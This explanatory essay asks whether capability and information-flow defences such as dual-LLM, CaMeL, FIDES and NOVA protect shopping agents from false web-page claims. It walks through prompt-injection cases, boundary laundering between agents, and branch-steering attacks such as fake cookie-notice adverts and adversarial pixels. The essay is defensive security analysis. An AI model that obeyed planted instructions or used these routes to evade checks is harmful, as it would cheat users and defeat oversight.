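# Can capability-based and information-flow designs protect AI agents from false claims on web pages?

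## False claims, prompt injection and a shopping example

An AI agent is a language model that carries out a task by calling tools, such as a browser or a payment service. A browsing agent takes a request in plain language and carries it out on ordinary websites by opening and reading pages, filling in forms and pressing buttons. Much of the security research on such agents concerns instructions that attackers hide in web pages, and several groups have designed agents in which text on a page cannot change which actions the agent takes. A page can also mislead an agent without containing any instructions, for example if it lists the wrong price or if the shop behind it uses another company's name. It is much less clear how far the same designs help in that case.

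Companies already offer such agents to the public. Google's Chrome help page, *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*, lists comparing products, searching for deals and adding items to a cart among the agent's tasks. The user approves a plan, and Gemini chooses which sites to visit and may hand control back to the user for the final payment. Google holds the user responsible for whatever the agent does, including unexpected purchases. Other systems let the agent pay. In November 2026 OpenAI introduced a "Wallet" that connects to the large card networks and lets agents complete purchases within limits set by the customer, according to *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test* (Wahba, 2026). Spending through agents is still small. *AI Is Supposed to be the Future of Shopping* (Landymore, 2026) reports that the payment processor Stripe recorded about $20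 million in orders from AI agents between Black Friday and Cyber Monday of 2026. Over the same days a year earlier, Stripe processed $40 billion in payments of all kinds.

### How a browsing agent works

Most browsing agents run a loop called ReAct, short for "reasoning and acting". *Web Agents Should Adopt the Compile-and-Execute Paradigm* (Piet, Chow and colleagues, 2026), a position paper from UC Berkeley, presents the loop in five lines of code. The agent observes the current page. The model receives the user's goal, the history so far and the new observation, and returns one action. The software executes that action, adds the observation and action to the history, and repeats the loop until the task is done.

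Some agents receive a screenshot of the page, while others receive its underlying structure or its accessibility tree, an outline that browsers produce for screen readers. In each case the model only picks the action. *WebFovea* (2026) describes an agent that works from screenshots, in which the surrounding software performs the click and reports how the page reacted.

On a shopping task, the model might choose a product from a page of search results, choose "add to cart" on the product page, choose "check out" in the cart, and then fill in a payment form. Nobody has to write down the whole sequence beforehand, so the loop is flexible and works on sites that no developer prepared for it. But the model also reads a stranger's text immediately before every choice, often while the browser is logged in as the user.

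The loop has another weakness, which has nothing to do with orders. The agent knows about the shop only what its tools return. Zhan, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *How Adversarial Environments Mislead Agentic AI?*, put this formally. They treat the agent as a function $A(q, e)$ that takes a query $q$ and an environment $e$, meaning the outputs of the tools, and yields a response. An adversary swaps $e$ for an altered environment $\tau(e)$ such that

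$$A(q, \tau(e)) \neq A(q, e).$$

The condition is loose, since an honest price change could also satisfy it. But it shows that $\tau(e)$ need not contain an instruction. The agent only has to respond differently to a false world than it would to the real one. Zhan and colleagues complain that developers test whether agents can use tools correctly and never ask "what if the tools lie".

### An order and a wrong price

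A checkout page might contain an instruction, in small grey text, to send the user's card number to an outside address before continuing. Another version of the page might have no such instruction but list an item at $49 when the shop will charge $89.

The grey text is a prompt injection, which is text in outside content that the model takes as an instruction, so that it does something the user did not ask for. OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) and Google's help page define the term in nearly the same way. The wrong price is false-claim deception, in which outside content gives no instruction but makes a false claim that the agent acts on.

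Prompt injection works because a language model receives instructions and information through the same channel. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) compares it to SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types database commands into a web form and the database runs them. Programmers solved that problem by fixing the structure of the query before inserting the visitor's text, so that the database could no longer read the text as a command. Natural language has no grammar that would let a parser do the same for a model, so researchers have recently become interested in enforcing the separation outside the model, with ordinary code.

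A wrong price can mislead a model without exploiting any confusion between instructions and data. Even a model that separated the two perfectly would read "$49" on the product page, correctly classify it as data, and still get the price of the headphones wrong.

Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) dispute such a clean division in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*. They object to defining prompt injection as instructions hidden in data, and would count a false claim of authority as prompt injection. Their example is an email that requests a travel refund and says the department head has approved it. They argue that the problem is whether the approval really happened, and the agent may have no evidence of that when it has to decide. OpenAI makes a similar point about attacks on real products. It reports that the most effective injections increasingly resemble the tricks of a human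 con artist, and that for a filter that screens incoming text, spotting them amounts to "detecting a lie or misinformation".

These are fair points about attacks that combine a request with a lie, as many do, but there is still a reason to keep the narrower definitions. The refund email has to contain a request, because the user never planned to pay that refund. A dishonest shop doesn't need one, because the user has already told the agent to buy. The seller only has to make a profitable false claim about the goods. *ScamWorld* (Wu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) draws much the same distinction between online fraud, which criminals design to deceive humans, and malicious instructions, which attackers inject for a model to read. A fake shop built before shopping agents existed can deceive one without any changes.

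### Control flow and data flow

The programming terms "control flow" and "data flow" help explain the difference. Control flow is which actions an agent takes, in what order and under what conditions. Data flow is the path of values, such as a price read from a page, into the conditions and arguments of those actions. In the plan "find the product; if it costs at most $60, put it in the cart and pay", the steps and the "if" belong to the control flow. A price of $49 on the product page belongs to the data flow, because it goes into the comparison with $60 and may go on into the payment.

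Piet and colleagues use this distinction to classify attackers' goals. In control-flow hijacking, the attacker gets the agent to take actions the attacker chooses, such as logging in to the user's bank and wiring money. The researchers compare this to controlling the input of Python's eval function, which runs any text it receives as program code. In outcome manipulation, the task stays the same but the attacker changes its result, as when a seller steers an agent shopping for a well-known brand of watch towards a copy. This is more like changing one number inside a running program, which may send the program down another of its existing paths but can't add new ones.

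Chow, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm*, make the same distinction for Baya, an agent that writes a program for the whole task before it opens the live website. Data from the site can fill in values or select among the program's branches, but it cannot add an operation. They exclude outcome manipulation from what Baya protects against, and give the example of an agent buying a counterfeit instead of the genuine item.

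In both groups' examples, the dishonest seller still plants text that tries to manipulate the model, but *SPA* (2026), a paper on agents that persist from one query to the next, points out that an attack on data flow requires no explicit malicious instruction. The agent can follow exactly the sequence of actions the user intended and still transfer money to a bank account the attacker chose.

Piet and colleagues discuss the request "Add the best noise canceling headphones under $200 to my cart". They consider an attack within scope if a review of a $2,000 pair instructs the model to ignore the budget. They exclude fake praise for the second-best pair in the price range, because it could also fool a human shopper. Chow and colleagues exclude misinformation and false information altogether. These exclusions are reasonable for papers about control flow but less reassuring for users, who might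 grow suspicious of the page if they shopped themselves but may never see it when an agent shops for them.

### The headphone order

We can compare the designs using one order. A user asks an agent to buy new headphones of a named model from the manufacturer's own shop for at most $60. The agent reaches a shop that has the manufacturer's name and logo and lists the model as new for $49. In fact, the shop belongs to an unrelated reseller, the headphones are refurbished, and the checkout charges $89. The site contains no text addressed to the agent and no unusual requests, and the user asked for every action that leads to the purchase.

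A gap between the listed price and the final charge is common enough that the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) advises shoppers to work out the total cost, including shipping, taxes and other fees, before they compare offers. *Benchmarking Web Agent Safety under E-commerce Deceptive Interfaces* (2026) includes a version of this gap as a test scenario called "price drift", in which the item prices do not match the total at checkout.

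Unlike the other claims, the price is a number that can be compared with one in the payment request. The product page shows $49, and the payment request contains $89. A few lines of ordinary code can compare the $89 with the user's $60 limit, without knowing anything about headphones or judging the seller's honesty. The code has to check the amount the shop will actually charge, not a figure copied from the product page. The check can also miss a false price. If the checkout had charged $58, the order would have stayed within the user's limit even though the page showed $49.

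The shop's claim about its identity concerns who is being paid. Names and logos are weak evidence of identity because anyone can copy them, and the FTC warns that many bogus shops use photos and logos stolen from legitimate businesses. Wu and colleagues document a 2026 case in which a sponsored Google result for a television on wheels led through a redirect to a fake "ALDI" store, which had counters that faked scarcity and trust seals that named no issuer. The real ALDI, a supermarket chain, doesn't sell that television and has a different web address.

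Copying a company's logo does not give an impostor the company's domain or its account with a payment service. Code can compare these identifiers as easily as it compares numbers, whatever the page says, but it needs the correct values to compare them with. The user specified $60 for the price but described the shop only as "the manufacturer's own shop", so someone or something has to turn that phrase into a particular address or merchant account. If the agent takes the answer from the page it is trying to check, the comparison is worthless.

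Even this much is missing for the description, because the user, the agent and the payment service cannot check whether the item is new before it arrives. The FTC advises shoppers to read the fine print for words such as "refurbished", but here the seller has not disclosed the fact anywhere. The card charge doesn't reveal it either, since it is $49 whether the pair is new or refurbished. Wu and colleagues ran into this problem when they rebuilt reported scam sites for testing. On many of them, the fraud came to light only after payment, for instance when the goods never arrived. An agent cannot fairly be blamed for missing what no page shows, so they made sure that each rebuilt site displayed some sign of the fraud before the final step, which a real seller's site may not do.

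### What a design can stop and what it can confine

The designs considered here include the dual-LLM pattern, plan-then-execute, CaMeL and FIDES. They are structural, meaning that their protection comes from how the parts of the system connect and from rules in ordinary code, regardless of how the model interprets what it reads. Their designers built them to defend against injected instructions. Narisetty and colleagues review this family of defences and list several harms that would remain even if the defences worked exactly as intended, including misleading text. They write that controlling an agent's actions does nothing about an injection "whose payload is text", such as a poisoned document that produces a misleading summary.

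Action controls don't stop a misleading summary, but they might catch the false price of the headphones. The summary goes to a human reader without passing through a tool call, so a rule about tool calls doesn't apply to it. The false price also arrives as text, but it leads to a payment, which is the sort of action these systems check. Whether the check catches anything depends on which values the rule compares and where those values come from.

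A structural design may stop a false claim or only confine it. It stops the claim if the harmful action that depends on it does not go through; in the shopping example, the agent never pays the $89. It confines the claim if the action goes through and the user is cheated, but limits set before the agent read the page cap the loss. For example, the user might end up with refurbished headphones but pay no more than $60, with no other purchase made and no card number sent elsewhere. OpenAI recommends thinking about manipulation in this second way. It compares the agent to a customer-service worker whom some callers will inevitably fool, and whose employer therefore limits the refunds the worker can grant.

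An agent that acted on no outside information would avoid every false claim, but it would be unable to shop. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian make this objection to strict isolation in general, because a system that cuts all dependence on outside content also cannot act on content that is true. A useful defense has to let the agent act on the $49 price when it is accurate.

Stopping and confining don't require the system to detect a lie. A rule against charges above $60 would block the $89 payment even if the product page had shown that price from the start.

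## How a fixed plan carries a false value to the checkout

In the structural designs, a model chooses the agent's actions without first reading text from strangers, but something still has to read the web page and pass on what the task needs. The designs differ mainly in what reads the page and what form it returns the result in. These choices determine how the false $49 gets from the product page to the payment.

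### The dual-LLM pattern

In *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*, Willison (2023) proposed an assistant made of two language models connected by ordinary software called the controller. The planner, which he calls the privileged LLM, takes the user's request and can use tools. The quarantined LLM reads anything an outsider might have written. It has no tools, and designers should expect that it may "go rogue at any moment". The controller runs the tools, calls both models and stores the data.

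In his example, a user asks for a summary of their latest email. The planner instructs the controller to fetch the email and store it as `$VAR1`. The controller gives the planner only the variable's name. The planner then requests a summary of `$VAR1`, and the controller puts the email's text into the quarantined model's prompt and stores the resulting summary as `$VAR2`. Finally, the planner outputs "Your latest email, summarized: `$VAR2`", and the controller fills in the summary on the user's screen. If the email contains an order to delete the whole inbox, the quarantined model may try to follow it, but it can't delete anything, and the order never reaches the planner.

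Shopping is harder than summarising because the next action depends on what the page contains. A planner that receives the price only as `$VAR1` can't determine whether the price is at most $60. Willison allows an exception when the quarantined model has to pick from a fixed set of categories. The controller can then check that the output is exactly one of them and safely show it to the planner. So the planner could have the quarantined model check whether the price is at most $60, and the controller would accept only "yes" or "no".

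The quarantined model reads the dishonest shop's page correctly and gives the right answer to the question, "yes", so the planner goes on to buy. The planner is less likely to detect a fraud than an ordinary browsing agent, because the isolation that keeps hidden instructions from it also keeps out signs of fraud such as an odd web address or a badly copied logo. The quarantined model might detect these signs, but it can't report them if it may only answer yes or no.

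Willison called his own solution "pretty bad". He worried most about its complexity, because a single mistake that lets untrusted text reach the planner would undo all the protection.

### Plan-then-execute

Willison's planner can still choose each action after the controller reports that the previous one has finished, whereas a plan-then-execute agent chooses them all at the start. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the request "send today's schedule to my boss John Doe". The agent commits to two tool calls, one to read today's calendar and one to send an email to John's address, and it fills in the body of the email after reading the calendar. An attacker who has put text into a calendar entry can't add a third call or change the recipient, because the plan already fixes the calls and the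 address, but can change the body of the email in any way.

*Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (Del Rosario, Krawiecka and Schroeder de Witt, 2025) describes a planner and an executor. The planner, a strong model, produces a structured plan, such as a list that describes each step and names the tool it requires. The executor carries out one step at a time and may be a smaller model, a ReAct agent that handles only the current step, or plain code. Unlike the dual-LLM pattern, this design doesn't require a quarantine, so a model that executes a step may read the web page itself. The paper therefore recommends giving the executor only the tools for the current step. While it works out a total, for example, it should have the calculator but not the email tool. The paper also suggests an optional verifier, a person or another model, to check the plan before anything runs.

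None of these precautions would affect the headphone order. A verifier would find a sensible plan to open the shop, read the price and buy if it is low enough. The executor would have the right tool at every step. Del Rosario and colleagues state that the pattern does not secure the data that flows between steps. In their example, the agent finds a company report on the web, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can get a phishing message into that email without adding a step to the plan.

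To deal with this, they recommend measures such as searching tool outputs for known injection phrases and checking that data has the expected format. These have some chance of catching a phishing message. If the attacker instead changes the profit figure in the report, there is no suspicious phrase to find and the format is correct.

A bare list of tool calls also cannot express a condition, so either the executor has to judge whether the headphones are within the budget, or the plan has to be a program.

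### CaMeL's program and interpreter

CaMeL, which Google DeepMind published in 2025, uses a program as its plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues rebuilt and tested it, and they describe how it works in *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026). The planner sees the user's instruction and descriptions of the available tools, and writes a Python program for the task. The program can call the quarantined model like any other function. An interpreter written in ordinary code runs the program line by line, tracks which values each new value came from, and can check rules about those origins before it runs a tool.

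In one sample program, the planner wrote three lines without seeing any of the job applicants' records they handle. The first line fetches the records from a database and stores them as `raw_info`. The second has the quarantined model summarise `raw_info`, and the third passes the summary on for sending.

*The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) rebuilds the same design in a small formal language for agents. A quarantined call starts a separate conversation, clears its context, sends only the prompt and returns the answer as structured data. In the worked example, the program takes the sender's address from an email and replies to it. An instruction hidden in the email can't change the subject or body of the reply. But the address comes from the quarantined model's reading of the email, so the system keeps it marked as untrusted. In CaMeL too, according to *CaMeLoT* (2026), the quarantined model's output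 returns to the interpreter as tagged data. The tag stays attached to the value but doesn't alter it, so an untrusted 49 still passes a check for values below 60.

Peters-Gill and colleagues also define precisely what the design protects. A control-flow plan is a program that specifies which tools the agent calls, and in what order, for any values the tools may return. An agent has control-flow integrity if it always follows such a plan and the plan depends only on trusted information, such as the user's instruction and the tool descriptions. Under this definition, untrusted values may select among branches that the planner has already written, but they can't create new ones.

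Zhou, D'Antoni and Polikarpova (2026), in *Language-Based Agent Control*, ran CaMeL with four recent models on the Slack tasks of AgentDojo, a widely used benchmark for prompt injection. They paired each of 21 ordinary tasks with each of 5 injected ones, and CaMeL resisted all 105 attacks with every model. This is weaker evidence for the design than it looks, because their own system, ELBA, also resisted all 105 with its security rules switched off, so these injections may be too easy for current models. When they forced the parts of ELBA that read outside data to obey the injections, up to 42% of the attacks succeeded without the rules and none with them. They didn't run this harder test on CaMeL, but they expect its separation of planning from data to hold.

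With the rules about data switched off, CaMeL also finished only 13 to 17 of the 21 ordinary tasks, depending on the model. Switching the rules on reduced that to 4 to 6.

Peters-Gill and colleagues found a way around the protection in systems where one agent gives work to another. They built an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own planner and quarantined model, and asked the system to send a colleague a summary of job applicants on Slack. The database contained an instruction to email the data to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their plans, but the orchestrator included the summary in its request to the notification agent, whose planner treated the whole request as coming from its user. That planner added the email step, and the data went to the outside address.

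They call this boundary laundering. To prevent it, they send untrusted values to the next agent separately from the instructions. On a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, 12.9% of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL in each agent, and none with the separate channel.

A false price can take the same route. If a shopping agent tells a payment agent in plain words to "pay $49 to the manufacturer's shop", the payment agent's planner receives the seller's claims as if the user had made them. Sending the claims through a separate channel would preserve the fact that they came from a web page, but the price would still be wrong.

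### Tracing the headphone order

A CaMeL-style plan for the headphones might look like this:

```
page  = open_product_page()
price = quarantined_model("What does this item cost, in dollars?", page)
if price <= 60:
    buy(page)
else:
    tell_user("The headphones cost more than $60.")
```

The planner writes these lines from the user's request alone, before the agent opens the shop's website. When the program runs, the browser loads the product page and the interpreter stores it in `page`. The quarantined model reads the page and returns 49. The interpreter compares 49 with 60, finds the condition true and runs `buy`. That tool goes through the shop's checkout, which charges $89.

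The planner could add similar tests for the seller and for the condition of the headphones. It would have to know the manufacturer's name, which it could probably work out from the model the user asked for. The false claims would pass these tests too:

| Claim | What the quarantined model returns | Test in the plan | Result | The truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Price | 49 | At most 60 | Pass | The shop charges $89 |
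| Seller | The manufacturer's name | Same as the name in the plan | Pass | An unrelated reseller runs the shop |
| Condition | "New" | Equal to "new" | Pass | The headphones are refurbished |

The run did not violate control-flow integrity, because the agent took only planned actions, all of which the user had authorised. The quarantined model extracted the page's information accurately, and the interpreter's arithmetic was correct. The purchase was wrong because the program compared the user's requirements with the seller's statements.

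The fixed plan still limits the damage. Whatever the page contains, this program can't make a second purchase or send the user's files to the seller, because it has no lines that do so. But it doesn't limit how much the user pays, because the variable `price` only determines whether `buy` runs.

A more careful plan would check the total at the checkout instead, but both plans satisfy the definition of control-flow integrity. The user therefore depends on the planner to foresee which number matters.

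Beurer-Kellner and colleagues state a stricter principle, that once an agent has taken in untrusted input, it should be impossible for that input to trigger any action with harmful side effects. Read literally, this would rule out the headphone plan, in which an untrusted number triggers a payment, and would forbid an agent to buy anything because of a price it had read. Their own case study of a booking assistant applies the principle less strictly. A quarantined model may rate how well a hotel suits the user, and the agent then books the best one. A false description can earn a hotel a high rating even if it contains no instructions to the model.

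### A machine-checked analysis of dual-LLM agents

*On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, November 2026) defines agents of this kind exactly and proves theorems about them in Isabelle/HOL, software that checks every step of a proof. In the part on dual-LLM agents, a plan is a fixed list of commands. A command can read trusted input, read untrusted content, query the quarantined model, call a tool, or jump to another place in the list, possibly depending on a stored value.

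A query passes a list of values $a$ to the quarantined model and stores the answer in a variable. An honest model returns $q_V(a)$. Under attack, the model returns $q_O(o, a)$, where $o$ is the model's internal state and the attacker chooses the function $q_O$. This assumption is deliberately pessimistic because it lets the attacker decide the answer to every query using everything the query contains.

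Dongol then compares two agents that run the same plan under the same monitor, a piece of trusted software that allows or refuses each tool call. The reference agent has the honest model, and the other has the corrupted one. The corrupted agent counts as "relatively secure" if it reveals nothing about the user's private data that an attacker could not also have got from the reference agent, perhaps by sending it something different.

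Under these definitions, an injection cannot add a tool call, because only the plan contains commands that call tools. It can only make an answer wrong, and the plan then uses the wrong answer. The proofs concern what wrong answers can do to the user's privacy.

In one example, the agent's plan is to read Alice's private notes and an email from the attacker, have the quarantined model write a reply based on both, and send it. An injection makes the model quote the notes in the reply. The agent makes the same calls it would have made without the injection, but the attacker receives the notes. Labelling the notes as private and refusing to send anything derived from them prevents the leak whatever the quarantined model does, as long as the attacker can't see the refused requests. It also blocks a legitimate reply, because that would be derived from the notes too.

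The theorems depend on seven assumptions about the software around the models:

- A trusted interpreter runs the plan exactly as written.
- The model can reach tools and untrusted sources only through the monitor.
- Untrusted content reaches the model only after the monitor has allowed the agent to read it.
- A refused request has no effect that the attacker can see.
- The attacker can't observe the monitor or the agent's internal steps.
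- A new session clears everything the model has retained from untrusted content.
- The attacker can't write to the sources that the agent treats as trusted.

Some of these conditions are hard for a shopping agent to meet. According to Dongol, they fail if the agent runs a browser that bypasses the monitor. The analysis also excludes tools whose replies depend on what the agent sends them, such as a search engine that the attacker runs. A shop's own search box is also a tool of this kind.

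The analysis covers only leaks of private data. It excludes attacks that make the agent act without leaking anything, and it doesn't assess whether the planner wrote a good plan. It therefore doesn't cover a purchase at the wrong price.

Extending the comparison from leaks to purchases would still not catch the dishonest shop. In Dongol's setting, the attacker does harm by corrupting the quarantined model's answer, which the shop doesn't need to do. The product page shows $49, so the honest model returns 49 as the price, and the reference agent buys the headphones just as the other agent does.

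### Answers restricted to a number, a date or yes/no

Designers can limit what a corrupted answer can do by restricting its type. Willison's fixed categories are one example. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe another, the map-reduce pattern, named after an older method of processing large datasets in parallel.

Their example is an agent that has to find this month's invoices in a set of files and email the information to the accounting department. If one model read all the files, an instruction in any of them could make it send out other documents. In the map-reduce design, a separate model reads each file and may answer only "yes" or "no" to whether it is an invoice. The agent then collects the files marked "yes", and another model writes and sends the email. If the task needs a number instead, ordinary code can reject any other output.

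The most an attacker can now do with a malicious file is have it marked as an invoice. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues point out that the attacker could achieve this anyway by supplying an actual invoice. The design therefore limits what hidden instructions can do, but it is less reassuring for an accounting department, because invoices for goods that nobody delivered are a common form of fraud. The model would correctly mark such a file as an invoice, and no step in the design checks whether the company owes the money.

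The same limit appears in their other case studies. To summarise product reviews, a separate model reads each one and sorts it into fixed categories such as "good price" or "easy to use". A dishonest review can claim every advantage on the list, but it can no longer affect how the system reads reviews of rival products. To compare job applicants, quarantined models extract each candidate's years of experience and ordinary code subtracts one number from the other. Either an injection in the résumé or a lie by the candidate could inflate that number.

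For that last case, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues suggest showing the user which part of the résumé supports an answer. This would reveal whether the model had invented ten years of experience. But if the candidate falsely wrote "ten years", the user would see that statement, which seems to confirm the answer.

Type restrictions are nevertheless very effective against instructions. In Dongol's framework, if nothing that reaches a model can work as an instruction, the agent takes the same steps as the reference agent, whatever the plan. Dongol mentions an interface that passes only values of a fixed form as one way to achieve this. The number 49 can't contain an instruction to send the user's card details elsewhere or a claim that the offer is the last pair in stock, but it can still be the wrong price.

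### Measurements from the Firewalls experiments

*Firewalls to Secure Dynamic LLM Agentic Networks* (Abdelnabi, Gomaa and colleagues, 2025) measures how much manipulation gets through after software converts free text to a fixed format. It studies conversations between a user's assistant and an outside agent, such as a travel company's. The outside agent may pressure the assistant, make misleading claims, or try to talk it out of the user's requirements.

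Their "Language Converter Firewall" handles each incoming message in three stages. First, a model turns the message into named fields. For example, "About 145 euros a night, from the 15th to the 18th of March" becomes a price per night and a range of dates. Next, ordinary code checks every field. A price must be a number and may have to lie within a set range, while a room type must come from a fixed list. The firewall removes anything that doesn't fit a permitted field, including urgency and flattery. Finally, it replaces names with neutral labels such as "hotel_1", so that nobody can hide an instruction in a hotel's name.

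The researchers tested the system on ConVerse, a benchmark with 864 attacks in travel planning, real estate and insurance. Some attacks try to extract private data. The security attacks try to change the assistant's choices, stop it from completing the task, or get it to take unauthorised actions. A second firewall removes unnecessary personal details from what the assistant can see. With both in place, the success rate of security attacks in travel planning fell for all four models:

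| Model | No firewall | Both firewalls |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 55.3% | 3.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 32.6% | 2.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19.0% | 1.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.4% | 1.1% |

Most of the protection came from the conversion. With that firewall alone, GPT-5's rate fell to 1.1%, which is too close to 3.3% to tell the two set-ups apart, given the margins of error. With only the removal of personal details, it was 30.8%. Across all three domains, the two firewalls together reduced GPT-5's rate from 60% to 3%. The rating of GPT-5's travel plans under security attacks also rose from 7.7 to 8.3, perhaps because the assistant had less irrelevant text to process.

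These large effects suggest that most of the manipulation in the benchmark worked through wording or through requests that didn't belong in the task. We can't infer from them how often a false price would succeed, because the success rates combine pressure, misleading claims, attempts to override the user's preferences and unauthorised requests, and the firewall treats these differently. It removes a misleading claim if there is no field for it. If there is a field, the code checks the claim's type and perhaps its range, but not whether it is true.

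The headphone seller's claims would each fit into a field. A price of 49 is a valid number in a plausible range, and "new" would be on any reasonable list of conditions. The borrowed name would become something like "shop_1", so the famous brand would no longer influence the assistant, but the assistant also couldn't notice that the name and the web address don't match. When the assistant replies, the software puts the original name back.

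The method also requires a narrow task. Abdelnabi and colleagues consider the method infeasible for general applications such as a search engine, where the model has to read whole websites. Even for their three domains, the formats had 112 to 217 fields, which a model worked out from examples of honest conversations. A format for buying headphones might well be manageable, but a general shopping agent would need one for every kind of product.

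## When a false value chooses between planned branches

The headphone plan had one condition, whether the price was at most $60, and a `buy` tool that handled the checkout. Most websites offer no such tool, so the agent has to click and type to make the purchase, and a planner that can't see the page has to prepare for whatever might appear on it.

### Planning for an unseen page

Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) took on this problem in *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too*, which adapts CaMeL to computer-use agents that look at screenshots and operate the mouse and keyboard. CaMeL's planner never sees those screenshots, and its tools are much vaguer. A call to `send_email(to, subject, body)` does the same thing everywhere, but `click(x, y)` might log the user in, delete a file or open a malicious site, depending on what is at that spot.

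They found that computer tasks are more predictable than they look. Many web tasks raise the same early questions: whether a browser is open, whether it shows the right site, and whether a cookie notice is in the way. A planner can write a branch for each likely answer in advance. Their method, NOVA ("Navigating via Observation, Verification, and Action"), has the planner build its program from these checks and branches. The quarantined model describes the screen. A function called `verify_hypothesis` then has a model compare the description with a condition the planner wrote beforehand, such as "a cookie popup is visible", and return OK, FAIL or UNKNOWN. The program acts only after this check.

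The resulting plans are long. On OSWorld, a benchmark of 369 tasks in real desktop programs, CaMeL-NOVA's plans averaged 41.1 tool calls, 39.7 branches and 213 lines of code. On AgentDojo, where the tools resemble `send_email`, CaMeL's plans averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches. Roughly half of the steps in the OSWorld plans were fallbacks that a given run never used. About 24 of the 40 branches in those plans depended, directly or indirectly, on a quarantined model's output, compared with about 2 in the AgentDojo plans.

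The extra branches make the design usable. Foerster and colleagues tested CaMeL on 60 tasks that UI-TARS, a small open model, could complete when it saw the screen directly. With UI-TARS as the quarantined model, CaMeL completed 11 of them within three attempts without NOVA and 35 with it.

The paper also reports that UI-TARS's score on the whole benchmark rose from 24.4% to 29.0% under CaMeL-NOVA, but the higher figure allows three attempts per task and the lower one only one. On the first attempt, CaMeL-NOVA completed 51 of the 339 tasks that the benchmark can score automatically, against 60 for UI-TARS alone. Claude Sonnet 4.5 lost more, since of 109 tasks it had solved alone, it solved 31 on the first attempt under CaMeL-NOVA and 62 within five. *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* (Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues, 2026) reports that, with the newer Sonnet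 5, a later design that also plans without seeing the screen scored 38.8%, against 51.0% for an ordinary agent. Agents can therefore plan without seeing the screen, but they still fail a good share of the tasks they could otherwise complete.

### A yes or no as a control signal

In this style, part of the headphone plan might look like this:

```
seen = describe_screen("the product, its price and its condition")
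if verify(seen, "These headphones are on sale, new, for at most $60"):
    click(find("the button that buys the item"))
else:
    try_next_search_result()
```

Nothing on the page can add a line to this program, but the verdict alone decides which line runs next. Foerster and colleagues write that the quarantined model's data becomes "a control signal for branch selection", and whoever controls the page can influence it. They call this attack branch steering. The attacker feeds the agent false observations so that it follows a harmful branch already in its plan. The attacker can also exploit the `find` function, because the plan specifies that the agent will click but not what it will click on.

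The dishonest headphone shop steers the agent this way when its false $49 price produces an OK. By contrast, the attacks that Foerster and colleagues built have to make a model misread the screen.

The researchers also tried NOVA on FIDES, whose planner chooses one action at a time while the system hides the values that tools return. Because the planner could not branch on a hidden verdict, they had to relax this rule and give it access to yes/no values. They limited how often it could query the same variable, since enough yes/no answers would reveal the hidden text.

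A different remedy would be to make the model's judgment harder to sway. *Securing LLM Agents Need Intent-to-Execution Integrity* (2026) proposes a condition called judgment integrity, under which an agent's decision must not change when someone alters the untrusted data in ways irrelevant to the task. This would rule out a purchase that depended on flattery or on a hidden plea to the model. It wouldn't stop a false price from changing the decision, because the price is relevant to the task.

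### Two attacks and two checks

Foerster and colleagues demonstrated branch steering with two attacks, both of which an advertiser could mount from a banner on someone else's website.

One such attack is an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice. CaMeL-NOVA's plans routinely look for such notices and dismiss them, so the agent clicks on the advertisement and lands on the attacker's site. The attacker doesn't need to know much about the user's task, because the same routine appears in almost every browsing plan. The planner can't make the routine more specific, since it doesn't know what the real notice will look like.

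The other attack alters the pixels of a banner so that the quarantined model misreads the rest of the page. In the demonstration, the user wanted to browse a database of natural products on a drug-information site. The model instead returned the position of a link to one drug, with the explanation that this drug was a natural product. The researchers calculated the pixels from the internals of UI-TARS, which are public, so the result doesn't show how easily an attacker could do the same to a closed model. The attack also doesn't quite fit the term "branch steering", because the altered pixels changed where a click landed and not which branch ran.

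Researchers tried two checks against these attacks. In the first, a separate model compares the proposed click with the page's underlying code, which may contain an advertisement label that the screenshot doesn't show. The second keeps this comparison and adds a model from a different company, which compares the screenshot with the quarantined model's answer. The researchers hoped that an image crafted to fool one model wouldn't fool another. If a check finds a mismatch, the agent stops.

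| | Comparison with the page's code | Second model added |
|---|---|---|
| Fake notice in a simple image advertisement | Alarm in 6 of 10 runs | No figure reported |
| Fake notice in an advertisement with its own code | Fails | Alarm in 5 of 10 runs |
| Altered pixels | Fails | Fails |
| False alarms on harmless tasks | 4 of 17 | 3 of 17 |
| False alarms on harmless browser tasks | 3 of 8 | 3 of 8 |

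The comparison with the code works when the advertiser can supply only an image and a link, because the website's own code still marks the area as an advertisement. Some advertising formats also let the advertiser supply code, and the fake notice then replaces that label. The altered pixels passed even the fuller check, which the researchers had set to favour security despite many false alarms. The quarantined model's answer looked like a reasonable response to the request, and neither the screenshot nor the code contained anything suspicious.

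Nearly all the false alarms came from real cookie notices that a checker wrongly flagged as fake. The numbers are small, but an agent that halts on three of eight ordinary browsing tasks would be hard to sell. The checks were also expensive, since CaMeL-NOVA used 1.88 times as many tokens (the units of text that model providers charge for) as the unprotected agent, and 6.57 times as many with the fuller check.

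In some runs, the fake notice happened to fail because the plan's question specified a button, which an advertiser who can supply only an image can't create. Narrower questions give an attacker fewer ways to supply a false answer, and they add no overhead.

Neither check would help with the headphones, because at best the checks establish that the agent has read the page correctly. Both detect disagreements, either between the picture and the code or between two models' readings. The shop's page shows $49 in both the picture and the code, and any competent model will read it as $49.

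CaMeL and FIDES both include rules about which data may reach which tool. Foerster and colleagues left out this main part of the design to obtain what they call a worst-case baseline. They argue that such rules are hard to write for clicks, which have no fixed meaning, that most users lack the expertise to write them, and that a model trained to write them could make mistakes. Their results therefore apply to a fixed plan alone and don't show that CaMeL's rules fail against steering.

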